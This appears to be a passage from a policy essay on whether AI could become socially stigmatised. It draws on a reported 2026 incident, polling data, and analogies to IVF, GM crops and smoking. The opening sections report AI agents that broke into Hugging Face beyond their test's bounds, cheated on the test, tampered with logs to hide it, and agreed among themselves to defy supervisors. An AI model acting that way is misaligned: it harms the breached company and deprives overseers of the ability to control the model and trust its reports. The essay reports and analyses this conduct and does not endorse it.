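During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The incident was closer to the He Jiankui affair than to the Halabja attack. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported on 22 July that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

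Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified at a Senate hearing on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that about 700 of them had taken part in the break-in, according to Liu. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test, then spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with logs. Axios adds that they acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. If more capable systems get better at hiding what they do, there may be fewer warnings as the danger grows.

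The breach had one obvious feature that could help create a stigma, a company to blame. But nobody died, the victim was another technology company, and there is nothing to photograph because most of the evidence consists of messages and logs.

Politicians of both parties took the breach seriously. Senators from each party separately demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Solender and Curi (*Scoop*, 2026) reported on 10 September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation. Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Altman declined to testify at the hearing. The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking no damages but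 a court order to keep the company and its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

At the hearing, Hawley proposed the principle "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, pointed out that criminal law usually depends on proving human intent, which is difficult when a system has acted on its own. He suggested strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, for AI agents that kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. These are sensible ways to treat a dangerous product, but a taboo rules out an act even if the victims are compensated, as with a government's use of nerve gas.

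Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, called the recent incidents "our warning shots". Senators disagreed about how to respond. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy.

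Sanders and Casar responded to the breach with their bill to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that on the same day, two other members of Congress introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Casar was shocked that Congress had passed no new guardrails two months after the breach. China, by contrast, had imprisoned the culprit thirteen months after the twins became news, though it could use an existing law against practising medicine without a licence.

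### Fear, distrust and condemnation

Americans are clearly worried about AI, but worry is different from stigma. A patient can dread an operation and distrust the hospital without stigmatizing surgery, which would mean thinking that it is wrong and that surgeons should be ashamed of doing it.

Pollsters have asked about all three attitudes. Pew Research Center's *Wave 195* (2026) and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) cover worry about AI and its pace. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked how open businesses are, and *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) covers right and wrong.

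| Attitude | Question | Sample and date | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | How "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel (Pew Research Center) | 3,488 adults, 22–28 June 2026 | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |
| Fear | Whether AI in the US is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace (Labow) | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
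| Distrust | Whether businesses are "doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI" (Quinnipiac University Poll) | adults, published 30 March 2026 | 76% no, 12% yes |
| Condemnation | "Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create artificial intelligence" (Eom and colleagues) | 2,519 adults, 7–16 October 2025 | 26.5% agree, 49.5% disagree |
| Condemnation | "Creating artificial intelligence is a matter of right and wrong" (Eom and colleagues) | same | 24.2% agree, 39.0% disagree |

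Fear and distrust are about two or three times as common as condemnation. Only 7% of respondents strongly agreed that it is wrong to create AI, and fewer than a quarter saw it as a moral question. But the researchers had described AI to them using examples such as self-driving cars and apps that recommend music. Respondents might have answered differently if asked about superintelligence, or if asked the same question nine months later, after the breach.

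Fear can grow without a disaster. Nearly all of the rise in concern about AI that Pew Research Center has recorded since 2021 came between December 2022 and summer 2023, just after ChatGPT became popular. Pew's latest survey ended about three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so it doesn't measure the breach's effect on opinion.

Some later polls suggest that fear has grown again. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. By then Amodei had published his essay and several other companies had disclosed incidents, so it is hard to know how much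 of this worry came from the breach. The gap between the parties is a bad sign for a taboo, which would need to survive a change of government.

People who thought AI wrong would presumably want to ban it, but most Americans prefer rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that they wanted to slow AI down without stopping it. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* that 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. Question wording matters a great deal. In the institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when standards were offered as an alternative. Campaigners should therefore be cautious about polls that offer only a ban or a pause.

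A minority of people do respond to AI much as they would to a taboo. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that between 6% and 44% of Americans opposed AI, depending on the use, and that most of these opponents would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. Some participants later did a task in which AI would help them, and those whose moral objections were one standard deviation stronger (a typical distance from the average) used it 42% less. In terms of the inequality, many of these people have an *s* larger than *g*. But they are refusing to use AI, whereas a ban on superintelligence depends on engineers refusing to build it.

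The same study found that news headlines from 2018 to 2024 moralized AI about as much as genetically modified crops. Those crops became controversial without any visible catastrophe. European farmers grow very few of them, while American farmers grow them on more than 90% of their maize and soybean land. A moral objection of this strength seems able to stop a technology in one place while it becomes routine in another, which would not be enough for superintelligence.

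### When everyone uses it

More than a billion people now use AI, so it may come to seem ordinary before a stigma can form. This happened with in vitro fertilization. In the early 1970s, prominent doctors and theologians condemned fertilizing human eggs in a laboratory, and some predicted deformed babies. In July 1978, newspapers printed pictures of Louise Brown, a healthy baby conceived this way. In a poll the next month, about 60% of Americans approved of the procedure, and more than ten million people have since been born through it. Critics had objected to a procedure that hardly anyone had seen succeed, and their objections became harder to defend once people could see parents with a healthy baby.

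So far, familiarity with AI has not made people less afraid of it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 online survey of 5,154 adults, a non-random sample weighted to match the population. The share who had used a major AI tool had risen from 50% to 72% in under two years, while the share angry about AI had risen from 19% to 30%. Among daily users, 48% were worried, almost the same share as among everyone else. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' views of AI had become less favorable after improving for two years, and that young adults' views had worsened the most.

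Familiarity may still prevent condemnation, because people who use a chatbot at work would partly be condemning themselves. But respondents to the Rutgers survey distinguished between using AI and deferring to it. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision about a job, a loan or a prisoner's parole without human supervision, and about half would keep it out of such decisions altogether. If a stigma forms among daily users, it seems more likely to attach to putting AI in charge than to AI itself. That would help campaigners against superintelligence, whose main fear is a system that nobody controls.

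People came to stigmatize cigarettes, a familiar product, without any single disaster to prompt them. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and most offices had ashtrays. By the early 2020s the figure was about 11%, and smokers had to go outside. Doctors gathered statistics linking smoking to lung cancer, and in the 1980s they showed that smoke also harmed bystanders, which gave people a moral reason to object as well as a medical one. But the change took decades, and millions of smokers died in the meantime.

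Cigarettes changed little between 1965 and 1985, so evidence against the earlier ones applied to the later ones. But getting used to one AI model teaches people little about the dangers of the next. Companies nonetheless present each new model as a better version of the last, so customers might receive the first model that nobody could control as an update.
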